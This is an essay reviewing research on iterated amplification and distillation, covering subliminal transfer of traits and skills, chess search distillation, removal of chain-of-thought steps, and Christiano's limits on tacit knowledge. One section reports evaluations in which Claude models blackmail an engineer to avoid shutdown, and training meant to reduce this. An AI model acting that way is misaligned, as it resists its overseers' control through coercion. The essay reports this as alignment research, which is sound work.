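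Their explanation is that a student with much freedom and few examples can memorise them one by one, whereas a student with less freedom, or with too many examples to memorise, has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as a stronger preference for cats. If so, unstated patterns should pass more readily in large training sets, which would help distillation, but complex patterns would probably be harder to pass on than simple ones.

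### Whether a skill can pass

The evidence on preferences has a weakness as an answer to the tacit-knowledge objection, because in most of the experiments the teacher got its trait from a sentence or two in its prompt. A message could carry the same sentences, so passing on the trait doesn't require distillation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits also pass from teachers that acquired them by training, but a trait such as a fondness for cats is easy to put into words however the teacher acquired it.

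Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a model can pass on knowledge that is very hard to put into words. They built a tiny neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict its outputs. The teacher then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 unrelated requests. A filter removed anything with digits or with words from the task. They trained a student, which started from the same model as the teacher, on the remaining text. The table compares the student's average error on the number task with that of other methods.

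| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.05 |
| Student, trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word | 3.73 |
| Best linear formula | 4.48 |
| The average answer every time | 5.46 |
| Original model with 128 examples of the task in its prompt | 5.59 |
| Student, trained on the words the teacher wrote | 5.88 |
| Original model with a description of the network's design in its prompt | 12.30 |

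The student trained on probabilities learned part of the function from text that never mentioned it. Its predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for the linear formula. Repeating the experiment with two other random networks gave similar but weaker results. No prompt the researchers tried came close to the student's result, although 128 examples in a prompt are far fewer than the 50,000 the teacher needed.

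A steering vector that the researchers trained directly on the task did as well as the student on ordinary test questions. When they added one half to every input, the vector explained only 11 per cent of the variation, while the student explained 29 per cent. The student had therefore learned more than a fixed shift in its activations, so the account by Blank and colleagues does not cover everything that examples can pass on.

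The student that trained on the teacher's words learned to answer with four numbers but learned nothing else about the task. In iterated amplification, H also supplies only words. Training on plain words did pass on a more familiar skill, counting letters in a string of words. The original model counted correctly 27 per cent of the time, and a teacher trained on the task 95 per cent. After training on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests, the student reached 60 per cent. The best written instructions brought the original model to only 30 per cent. But the student could already count letters to some extent, and training may have strengthened that ability without adding anything new.

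The skill did not pass between different models. After the same kind of training, Nemotron, a student from another model family, got 9.5 per cent of the counts right, about as many as before. It reached 81 per cent when it trained directly on letter counting.

The student in iterated amplification's distillation step has an easier task than the students in these experiments. It trains on answers to questions that require the skill, whereas Dubiński and colleagues removed every visible connection to the skill from their examples. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an essay on copying a strong model into a weaker one, assumes that a student can learn a capability only if the examples demonstrate it, but leaves open how much unstated knowledge the student can infer from them. In all the experiments on subliminal learning, the teacher had the trait or skill before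 it wrote any examples.

### Demonstrations that did not carry over

A model can still learn too little from examples on the right subject. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts by the AI company Anthropic to stop its Claude models from using unethical means to reach a goal. In fictional tests, a model receives a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests.

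To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers generated thousands of new dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent, although every example showed the right conduct in a situation much like the test.

The researchers then changed how they produced the examples. They gave the model extra instructions that led it to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation in its responses, then deleted those instructions before training. With the best instructions, misbehaviour fell to 3 per cent. Comparing sets of equal size gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The new responses may have been better in other ways too, but they demonstrated the same conduct, since the model refused in both sets.

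Even this success was partly specific to the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. Another set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, looked much less like the test. Training on three million tokens of these examples reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better in the audits.

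The advice worked because of its quality. In the last step of producing it, a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AI systems that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent, even though this material did not demonstrate good behaviour in the format of the test.

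These results count against the hope that examples will make up for missing explanations. Examples that included reasons taught the most. An expert with tacit knowledge can't give reasons, only bare demonstrations, which taught the least. The comparison is limited because it concerns moral conduct in one company's models. A student that learns to recognise diseases from labelled cases may need no reasons as long as later cases resemble the ones it trained on. Missing reasons are more likely to matter when a new round of amplification raises new kinds of question.

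### Training on examples compared with reading them

A language model can also learn from material in its prompt, without training. This is called in-context learning, and it is closer to what a worker in amplification does with a message.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares in-context learning with fine-tuning, using invented information so that a model cannot know the answers from its original training. It gives a model the same material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then tests what the model can do with it. For example, if the material states that one imaginary animal is larger than another, a simple test of generalisation would be to ask which is smaller. Fine-tuned models can generalise "surprisingly" narrowly, and in some cases a model with the same information in its prompt does better.

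Dubiński and colleagues found the reverse for skills. Examples of letter counting in the prompt made the original model worse at it, while training on 39,600 examples raised its accuracy from 27 to almost 98 per cent. This was not a controlled comparison, because the prompt contained far fewer examples than the training set. Still, the two results are compatible. A model can reason about a few facts in its prompt and draw conclusions that nobody wrote down, while training is better suited to a pattern that shows only across thousands of cases.

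The 2025 study also combined the strengths of both. The researchers had a model read the information in its prompt and write down what follows from it, then added these inferences to the training data. Models fine-tuned on this data generalised better, both on the invented material and on other benchmarks. The procedure resembles a round of iterated amplification, but it improves the student by putting more of the knowledge into words before training, which can't be done with tacit knowledge.

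## Can slow, explicit reasoning be turned into fast intuition?

Someone who has solved hundreds of similar problems often sees the answer to the next one without going through the steps. Christiano's strongest claim about factored cognition is that amplification works well for this kind of intuition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the scheme, had offered calculus as an example of understanding that a crowd of short-lived workers could not share. Christiano replied that people can distribute anything they can formalise, since formal statements pass easily from one worker to another. In his view, intuition is then a faster way to reach answers that people could also reach slowly with the formal rules.

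Suppose several workers share the task of finding the slope of x² sin x. One works out that the slope of x² is 2x, and another that the slope of sin x is cos x. A third, who knows only the rule for products, combines these results into 2x sin x + x² cos x. A practised student writes this answer down at once, and a model trained on thousands of such answers could learn to do the same.

The claim does not cover skills that people learned from data and never formalised. It requires the tree of workers to reach the right conclusion eventually, and a fast network to learn to produce that conclusion without working through the steps. The tree can be very slow, because with distillation a deeper tree mainly means more rounds of training.

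### AlphaZero as a model of the loop

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano used DeepMind's Go program as a working example of the loop. The program's successor, AlphaZero, applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero's neural network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win, and the search improves on these fast judgements.

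The search follows one line of play after another from the current position. At each point it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries from that position in total, and c is a constant. Q(a) is the average of the estimates found so far beyond that move. The search tries probable moves early, but the second term shrinks with every try, so other moves get their turn. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for every move on the line.

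Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 60 per cent and a knight sacrifice 10 per cent. The sacrifice's average starts low because the position just after it looks bad. Later the search follows the sacrifice five moves deep and finds positions that the network rates as winning. The average rises, so most of the remaining tries go to the sacrifice. After 800 tries, the counts might be 560 for the sacrifice, 160 for the quiet move and 80 for everything else.

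These counts, expressed as 70, 20 and 10 per cent, become the training target. Training adjusts the network to predict these percentages from the position alone, and the target does not include the five moves that justified the sacrifice. After many such examples, the network gives similar sacrifices a high probability before any search. The next search starts from this better guess and can use its tries to look further ahead.

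The resulting intuition replaced much calculation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 games and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### The missing outside signal

AlphaZero gets information from the rules of the game in two places. When a line of play ends in checkmate, the search records the actual result instead of an estimate. The network also learns to estimate who will win by training on the results of finished games. In his comparison, Christiano counts playing the game to its end as part of the amplification step, so his teacher in Go includes the result determined by the rules.

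Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification as closely related to Expert Iteration, which trains a network to imitate a search that the network itself guides. The difference is that iterated amplification uses no external reward. If AlphaZero's network overrates a certain kind of attack, the program loses games and later training corrects the estimate. In iterated amplification, if H and the model both overlook the same consideration in a transit plan, their answers agree and nothing in the loop exposes the omission.

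Go also has a single measure of success. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that people rarely distinguish a Go program's ability from its alignment (whether it pursues what its users want), because winning measures both. An assistant that plans a transit system could be very capable and still pursue something its users don't want.

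Another critic of the scheme saw a problem with tree search itself, since its branches often inform each other. A player who discovers in one line that the enemy king is weak will look at every other line differently, and a scientist's sense of a problem changes during months of work on it. Workers who only pass questions down and answers up cannot share such a change of view while they work. AlphaZero doesn't carry such a change from one branch to another either, because its network stays fixed during a game.

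Christiano answered that a worker in one branch can have another entire branch worked out again as a subquestion. This multiplies the work enormously, but the size of the imaginary tree matters little if distillation replaces most of it. His answer covers discoveries that a worker can state, such as the weak king, but a shift in intuition that nobody states can't be passed on until the next distillation.

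### How much of a search a network can absorb

Chess allows a direct test of how much playing strength remains without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer rates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest rating, without considering the opponent's possible replies.

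The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level on that scale, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. It had seen only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions in training, so memory cannot explain the result. But its rating against other programs was 2299. The table gives ratings from a tournament among programs, where a player rated 400 points above its opponent scores about 91 per cent of the points.

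| System | Rating of the network without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, choosing by move probabilities | 1777 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, choosing by estimated result | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, choosing by move probabilities | 2292 | 2858 |
| Leela Chess Zero, choosing by estimated result | 2418 | 2858 |
| The 270-million-weight transformer | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

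Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. In every row, search adds more than 400 points that training could not pass on to the network. The network's intuition becomes strong but levels off below the slower search. When it stops improving under this kind of training, the gain a from amplification equals the loss d from distillation, in Nguyen's terms.

The transformer judges moves without a plan, which can stop it from converting an overwhelming position into a win. Many moves in such a position have an estimated winning chance close to 100 per cent, and the transformer sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them, which could lead to a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in these positions. They concluded that perfect distillation of Stockfish was "still beyond reach".

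Stronger networks have since appeared, including Chessformer, a transformer from the Leela project that learned to predict the visit counts of a search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) regard it as the strongest network that plays without search, and they start from it in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They give two reasons why copying a search is poor preparation for playing without one. The visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. And because the training positions come from games played with search, the network's own weaker moves lead it into positions unlike those it learned from.

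Earlier work on a smaller related network had found that the winning move in a puzzle often emerges in the middle layers, but the last layers then replace it with a safer one. When Chessformer failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71 per cent of the time. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained it further on the results of games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 updates, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and on checkmates in four moves from 77 to 81 per cent. Its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly.

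The extra training recovered only near misses, solutions to which the original network had given a probability of at least about 5 per cent. A version trained on puzzles alone improved most at puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in games. So the remedy for a poorly distilled search was to have the student practise under its own conditions and to score it by wins and losses, but iterated amplification has no equivalent score.

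The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, on a different scale from the ratings in the table. The paper reports no known language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. The fast intuition in chess came from a search over positions and numbers, whereas the slow method in iterated amplification consists of written questions and answers.

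### Removing the written steps

Many language models reason slowly in words, writing out a chain of thought, or series of intermediate steps, before they answer. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), student models trained on these steps can inherit long and unnecessary reasoning from their teachers. The training has to remove the steps to produce an intuition.

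Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the written reasoning steps gradually. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. The researchers then delete the first symbol of the working from the training examples and train the model further, then delete the next symbol, and so on until only the question and the answer remain. Trained this way, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million weights, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy. When trained on answers alone, the same model was right 29 per cent of the time with four-digit numbers and never with nine-digit ones.

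This qualifies the warning by Evans and colleagues about multiplying large numbers in one step. The network could do the calculation, but it could not learn how from the answers alone. GPT-2 Small did reach a limit with eleven-digit numbers, which it could not multiply with all of the steps removed. With some steps left in, it exceeded 70 per cent accuracy at four times the usual speed.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradual removal can make this difference. The paper studies parity, a problem where the input is a row of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers in k secret positions. Suppose four positions count and a student has found three of them. The product of those three agrees with the answer only half the time, because the fourth number is as likely to reverse the sign as not.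 That is no better than guessing, so the gradient contains no information that the student is close.

If k grows in proportion to n, the number of examples needed to train on the answers alone grows faster than any fixed power of n. Written steps make the problem easy because each step multiplies only two factors. The first steps multiply pairs of secret numbers, and the next multiply pairs of those results. Huang and colleagues show the student all the steps, then remove one level of products at a time. For eight secret positions this takes three stages, and a three-layer transformer then gives the answer in one pass. The proof applies to a simplified transformer they designed for the purpose.

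In iterated amplification, the student trains only on answers, as in the version that fails, but the training still proceeds in stages. In the 2018 shuffling task, the student saw the intermediate results as answers to earlier, shorter questions instead of as lines in a chain of thought. A problem with no useful smaller questions would leave the student without these stages.

### Which kinds of reasoning become fast

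The 2024 work by Yu and colleagues, which improved a model's answers to a last-letter puzzle, also covered other slow methods. One of them, Branch-Solve-Merge, resembles factored cognition. To compare two answers, the model draws up criteria, judges the answers on each one separately and merges the verdicts. The researchers could train the model to give the final verdict directly, but they could not do the same for chain-of-thought reasoning about mathematics, a failure reported in The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models*.

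Newer models have partly overcome this failure. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher could read its own long reasoning about a problem, while the student saw only the problem. The student wrote an answer, and training brought its probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's. Kalwar and colleagues tried this on school mathematics and graph colouring, which involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.

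Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, trained a student model on questions with a fixed list of options. A teacher model reasoned about each question twice, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to the options each time. The student learned to produce the average of these probabilities immediately. Neither model received the correct answers to the 39,279 training questions.

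The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the first two rows, the direct answers in the third column come from a model trained on answers alone. In the other rows, they come from the original model.

| Study | Task and model | Direct answers without the method | Direct answers after it | With long written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0 | 99 | 100 |
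| Deng and colleagues | School mathematics, Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |
| Kalwar and colleagues | School mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 86 | 92 | 94 |
| Kalwar and colleagues | Graph colouring, Qwen3-4B | 29 | 12 | 92 |
| Duan and colleagues | Questions with fixed options, Qwen3.8-27B | 73.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |

The 92 per cent result in school mathematics is weaker evidence of fast intuition than it seems, because the student still wrote almost 300 tokens per problem, enough for a short worked solution. That was about an eighth as many as the teacher wrote. In graph colouring, the student wrote only about 70 tokens, and its accuracy fell below its level before training. Students that took over only part of the reasoning beat the teacher there by four or five percentage points while writing about half to two thirds as much.

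The average for questions with fixed options hides a similar split. On tasks such as recognising an emotion or a harmful request, the student recovered most of the gain from reasoning. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult academic questions, it recovered a quarter or less. Duan and colleagues conclude that distillation "transfers the weighing of options, not intermediate computation".

This may be because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can weigh many considerations at once but can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on each other. Choosing between two transit designs mostly requires weighing considerations, whereas to colour a graph, a model may have to try a colour, discover a conflict twenty points later and go back. Christiano's claim therefore holds better for reasoning that weighs many considerations than for reasoning that takes many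 dependent steps. Questions that need many dependent steps should still be split after training, as Evans and colleagues proposed.

### Repeating the step, and new problems

*ThinkSwitch* (Saini and Pandey, 2026), which cites the 2018 amplification paper, reports a very small experiment with several rounds of this kind of distillation. It begins with a model that reasons at length and a related model that answers directly. The first model answers 15 questions, and the second trains on the answers without the reasoning. Saini and Pandey then blend the two models' weights to make the next teacher, so the second model's progress carries into the next round.

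On 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition for American school students, the direct model improved from 10 correct answers to 20 and the reasoning model from 14 to 22. Both then levelled off. On 30 medical questions, the direct model improved from 13 to 18 and the reasoning model from 18 to 25. With so few questions, the exact sizes of these gains mean little. Amplification here consists of a single model thinking for longer, without splitting up the questions.

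Such gains are less certain on problems unlike the training examples. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, examined a method in which the teacher sees a successful solution and the error messages from a program's tests, and the student has to match the teacher without seeing either. An earlier evaluation had used the same programming problems for training and testing, but Adhinarta and colleagues reserved half for the test.

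On those new problems, self-distillation lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 percentage points, while reinforcement learning on the test results raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. The self-distilled models had made large gains on the problems they trained on and produced fewer distinct solutions to each, which suggests memorisation. In four of five experiments on science and software tool use, self-distillation in one field also lowered accuracy in the others, by 7 to 17 points on average.

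Both methods had access to the test results. Reinforcement learning rewarded whatever passed the tests, while self-distillation used the results only to inform a teacher, which the student then copied. This is a warning for iterated amplification, which depends on copying. The result is not general, since the students of Kalwar and colleagues carried their gains over to harder problems of the same type. But Kalwar and colleagues had discarded every training problem that the teacher got wrong, which requires having the correct answers.

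### Ramanujan's continued fraction

All these slow methods could at least produce an answer, but the stories about Srinivasa Ramanujan seem to describe answers that no slow method would have produced. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, cited him as the hard case for factored cognition. In one story, Ramanujan solved a difficult problem as soon as he was given it. When asked how, he said that the answer had to be a continued fraction, so he asked himself which one. Shah said this doesn't sound like something one could split up.

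The problem was a magazine puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers of all the houses before a certain house add up to the same total as the numbers of all the houses after it. If the street has n houses and the special house is number x, then

x(x − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2

which simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives 8x² + 1 = (2n + 1)². Now write a for 2n + 1 and b for 2x:

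a² − 2b² = 1

This is Pell's equation, and the standard way to solve it uses the continued fraction for √2. The continued fraction gives approximations to √2, including 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, and these three are all solutions a/b. The first gives house 6 in a street of 8, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 8. The third gives the answer to the puzzle, house 204 in a street of 288.

One reader of Zhu's essay replied with this reduction and argued that an experienced mathematician could see it within a minute. The step from Pell's equation to continued fractions would then be immediate, especially for Ramanujan, who used them throughout his work. In this case, the flash was a shortcut for steps that people can write down and that workers who each know one piece of algebra could follow.

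The most famous story has a similar explanation. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy mentioned that he had come in taxi number 1729, Ramanujan said it was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, points out that Ramanujan had written this down years earlier. Berndt believes Ramanujan worked out every result step by step.

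These replies explain the anecdotes better than they answer Zhu's doubt about whether explicit reasoning would have found Ramanujan's results. Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning can check the results, as mathematicians have done for most of them, but notes that no later mathematician has worked in Ramanujan's style. The route to Pell's equation is easy to write out once someone has pointed to it, but a tree of workers would have to choose that route from countless others.

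Christiano proposes handling flashes of insight in general by searching for them. The workers could generate huge numbers of candidate solutions, perhaps by recording what H would guess, and evaluate each one. Mathematics suits this approach because a proof can confirm a good guess. Training a network on the successes would resemble AlphaZero's training loop, with proofs in place of won games. In subjects without proofs, the workers have to judge the candidates themselves, and a large search may turn up a bad idea that convinces them.

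The slow reasoning might also require too much computation. A formal version of Christiano's hope assumes that HCH can match any comparable way of thinking using at most a fixed multiple of the computation. A critic replied that HCH might first have to work out how a Ramanujan-like program thinks and why its methods succeed, and that this could take far more computation than the assumption allows. Distillation makes a slow method fast only after the method has produced answers to train on.

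### Primitives

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, thinks the contrast between intuition and reasoning is misleading. In his view, all thinking consists of hidden computations, which he calls primitives, and conscious reasoning strings them together. People catch a ball or multiply eight by five without observing how their brains do it, but they speak of intuition only when they cannot explain the result afterwards. A programmer may have a primitive for 2¹², while someone else has to keep doubling until they reach 4,096. A chess master has primitives that judge whole positions, and Ramanujan had unusually large ones for certain kinds of mathematics.

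Factored cognition can split a chain of primitives but not a single primitive, so it must either rely on the primitives H already has or help H acquire new ones. People acquire them through talent and long experience, sometimes thousands of hours in one field, but each worker has only fifteen minutes. Choosing an expert as H provides a better starting set, but Harth argues that the tree can't expand it much.

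Harth's argument applies to HCH, where every worker is a fresh copy of the same person. The practical method can also store primitives in the model's weights, where the experience he says is missing accumulates over millions of examples. When a student learns to answer in one step a question that used to take a whole tree, it acquires something very like a primitive. In the shuffling task, finding the result of 50 shuffles took a long computation at first and later took a single call. AlphaZero's network likewise learned to judge positions that the search had at first needed hundreds of tries to judge.

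H can use these primitives without acquiring them, for example by asking the model how promising a position is and receiving a number. But H still decides what to ask and how far to trust the answer, using the same judgement as in the first round. A chess master, by contrast, uses a feel for positions to decide which lines are worth examining. If H cannot tell that a question calls for the model's new primitive, the primitive goes unused. The experiments avoided this difficulty because AlphaZero's search procedure and the shuffling program specify in advance when to call the network.

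### Whether the human is still needed

That feature of the experiments leads to an objection by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Christiano closely about the scheme. Christiano had suggested that researchers might find an algorithm that works but is far too slow to use, and that amplification could turn it into something competitive. Dai replied that the algorithm can then replace H, so no human is needed. Iterated amplification would then be one way to approximate a known algorithm, and a method designed for that algorithm might do it better.

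Christiano largely accepted the first point. He thought there was about an even chance that iterated amplification would work this way, if it worked at all. On the second point, he said the approximation would have to compete with AI systems that gain their abilities from large-scale trial and error, and he knew of no other method that could. He also expected people to remain more flexible than any hand-written program, even if each person saw only a tiny piece of a problem. Dai doubted this for tasks such as noticing that a request is ambiguous. He thought people who saw only tiny pieces would need training to do that, and he could not think of any training that would differ from telling them to carry out a hand-written algorithm.

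The clearest successes in turning slow methods into fast ones fit Dai's description. Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search, Stockfish, the procedure for long multiplication and the splitting programs of 2018, and these methods ran without human judgement. But nobody wrote the procedure that reasoning models use to think through a harmful request or a medical question. They learned it in training, partly from text written by people. In the experiments with these models, a model supplies the slow reasoning that H would supply in iterated amplification, and the student learns whatever judgement that model already has.

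## What happens to a skill that the human has but cannot explain?

Someone who grew up speaking French and English can translate a French sentence into good English without knowing how they chose the words. Wei Dai used this skill as a test case for iterated amplification because people seem unable to break it into smaller steps. He compared the knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a large neural network. The only way to access it is to show the person the kind of input they learned from, whole sentences in context.

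Christiano adopted the example and generalized it. A person sees many pairs (x, f(x)), such as phrases and their translations, and learns to predict f(x) from x. If the person can apply this skill only to a complete x, they cannot divide computing f into smaller jobs for others.

### Splitting the sentence anyway

Christiano proposed splitting such tasks anyway. The amplified system then translates without any worker reading the entire sentence, and the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and produce only the advice to consult a dictionary. An "impoverished overseer", as Christiano calls it, has replaced the original H and can respond only to the billion most common questions.

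Several workers can translate the French sentence "L'avocat n'était pas mûr" by dividing it up. One receives "l'avocat" and reports that it means either the lawyer or the avocado. Another receives "n'était pas mûr" and reports "wasn't ripe" or "wasn't mature". A third combines the reports and keeps the two results that make sense, an unripe avocado and an immature lawyer. A fourth chooses between them by checking whether the surrounding text is about a kitchen or a courtroom. The workers arrive at the right meaning because these steps require only knowledge that people can state. But a bilingual reader also notices whether the remark is affectionate or cruel and chooses English words to match, and the lists of meanings don't contain the knowledge needed to do this.

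Christiano sketched much the same procedure when Dai asked for a worked example. The workers consider the ways to divide a sentence in two, list the likely meanings of each part, and rate how plausible each combination is. Dai's English test sentence began "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". The procedure reaches the literal reading, on which certain children were restless. Dai also had in mind a reading on which the undisciplined children in general tended to be restless. Christiano thought the workers would need to do much more work to find that one, perhaps searching a very large collection of text for the idiom or checking meanings that a writer could have confused with the literal one.

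*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), a summary that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, describes translation as especially tricky because people have so little explicit knowledge about it. At some point, the workers would have to rely on a "brute statistical regularity", meaning they would observe that X commonly leads to Y but couldn't explain it further. One worker can send another such a regularity in a message, but a fluent translator probably relies on a vast number of them and could list very few.

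Dai also pointed out that a network can learn to translate from pairs of sentences, while a system that works through explicit meanings needs students that can do linguistics, which may be harder to learn than translation itself. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification. Mistakes are also harder to correct. When a customer sends back a bad translation, gradient updates to a network adjust all the weights that contributed to it. In a tree of workers, H stays the same, and nobody can easily tell which of the many subquestions caused the error.

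Christiano considers the loss acceptable as long as the impoverished overseer is still universal, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily intelligent, even if they never recovered some particular skills. He grants that such a group could never solve some problems that a single person can solve. The group would have to get the missing expertise from outside sources, such as people it consults.

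### A function that only H can compute

Christiano also described a model in which amplification provably cannot recover what H knows. Suppose H's brain contains a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of binary digits, and that a coin toss decided each value. The only way to learn a value is to read the string to H, one digit per second, and wait for the answer. If a round of amplification lasts 20 seconds, H can judge strings of up to 20 digits.

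There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of exactly 20 binary digits, and about as many shorter ones. Suppose the workers have collected H's answers for all of them, and a question now depends on f(s) for a 30-digit string s. The workers can split s into its first 20 digits and its last 10 and look up both pieces, but neither answer has any connection with f(s). For every function that fits all the collected answers and has f(s) = 0, another fits them equally well and has f(s) = 1. The workers can therefore only guess, and they will be right half the time.

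Further rounds don't help. Let L be the set of models that someone could build with a table of f that covers only strings of up to 20 digits. Amplifying a model A in L produces a system that consists of calls to A and 20 seconds of H's time. Anyone with the table could reproduce both, so the amplified system is no more capable than a model in L. Christiano calls this kind of barrier an obstruction.

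How much this matters depends on what f is about. If its outputs are only coin tosses, nobody needs them, because any others would do as well. If f records H's personal values, a system without it would miss H's finer preferences. Christiano considers this tolerable, because a system needs little knowledge of people to understand that they want to avoid anything terrible and stay in control. The problem is serious if f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a rival system that knew f could then outcompete one built by amplification.

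Christiano's argument covers only amplification, so this extension to training is an inference from his model. Suppose a student trains on H's answers for short strings and then receives the 30-digit string. If f is random, the training won't help, and the student will be right half the time. It would do no better on a 20-digit string that was missing from its training data.

If f has structure, training may change a great deal. Suppose f(s) is 1 whenever more than half the digits are ones, but H has no idea that this is the rule and simply finds that an answer comes to mind. The workers cannot get the answer for a long string by combining the answers for its parts:

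| Ones in the first 20 digits | Ones in the last 10 digits | f for each part | Ones in the whole string | f for the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 1 and 0 | 13 of 30 | 0 |
| 18 | 4 | 1 and 0 | 22 of 30 | 1 |

Workers who knew the rule could count the ones, but H can't tell them the rule. A student trained on the 20-digit strings may learn to add a fixed amount to its score for every 1 and subtract the same amount for every 0. If it treats the ten extra digits the same way, it will judge 30-digit strings correctly, even though H never judged one.

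H's answers don't guarantee this result. They are equally consistent with a function that follows the majority up to 20 digits and does the opposite for longer strings. The student succeeds only if its design and training favour the true rule. Training also has to find that rule. The addition model of Lee and colleagues often correctly added numbers one digit longer than those in its training examples, but Huang and colleagues showed that training on answers alone can fail completely on parity, even though the rule for parity is short.

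Christiano's definition of what amplification can reach excludes a student that extends f to longer strings. In his chain of models, each new model is at most as good as the amplified system before it, and this student would be better than the amplified system it learned from.

Translation lies between the two cases. Translations of short phrases show a lot about how to translate longer sentences, so a student trained on phrases would probably manage many sentences it had never seen. This training would help least where the right wording depends on the whole sentence.

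### How much of the input H may see

The 20-second limit in the model represents a design choice about how much of a question H may look at. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) named two versions of this choice that he found in discussions of Christiano's work. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and may look at as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit applies to replies from other workers as well as the original question. Larger inputs have to be passed along unread, as pointers like those in Ought's scheme.

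Christiano guessed that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ would probably not be. Saunders translated these numbers into things a person might see:

| Kind of input | Amount at 10⁸ possible inputs | Amount at 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
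| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |

Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ pairs. Typical English can fit more words into the same number of possibilities because each word limits what is likely to come next. At the upper end of the range, which Christiano considered unsafe, H could read many ordinary sentences whole and translate them as a bilingual person does. At the lower end, H sees a patch of six pixels, far too few to recognise a face.

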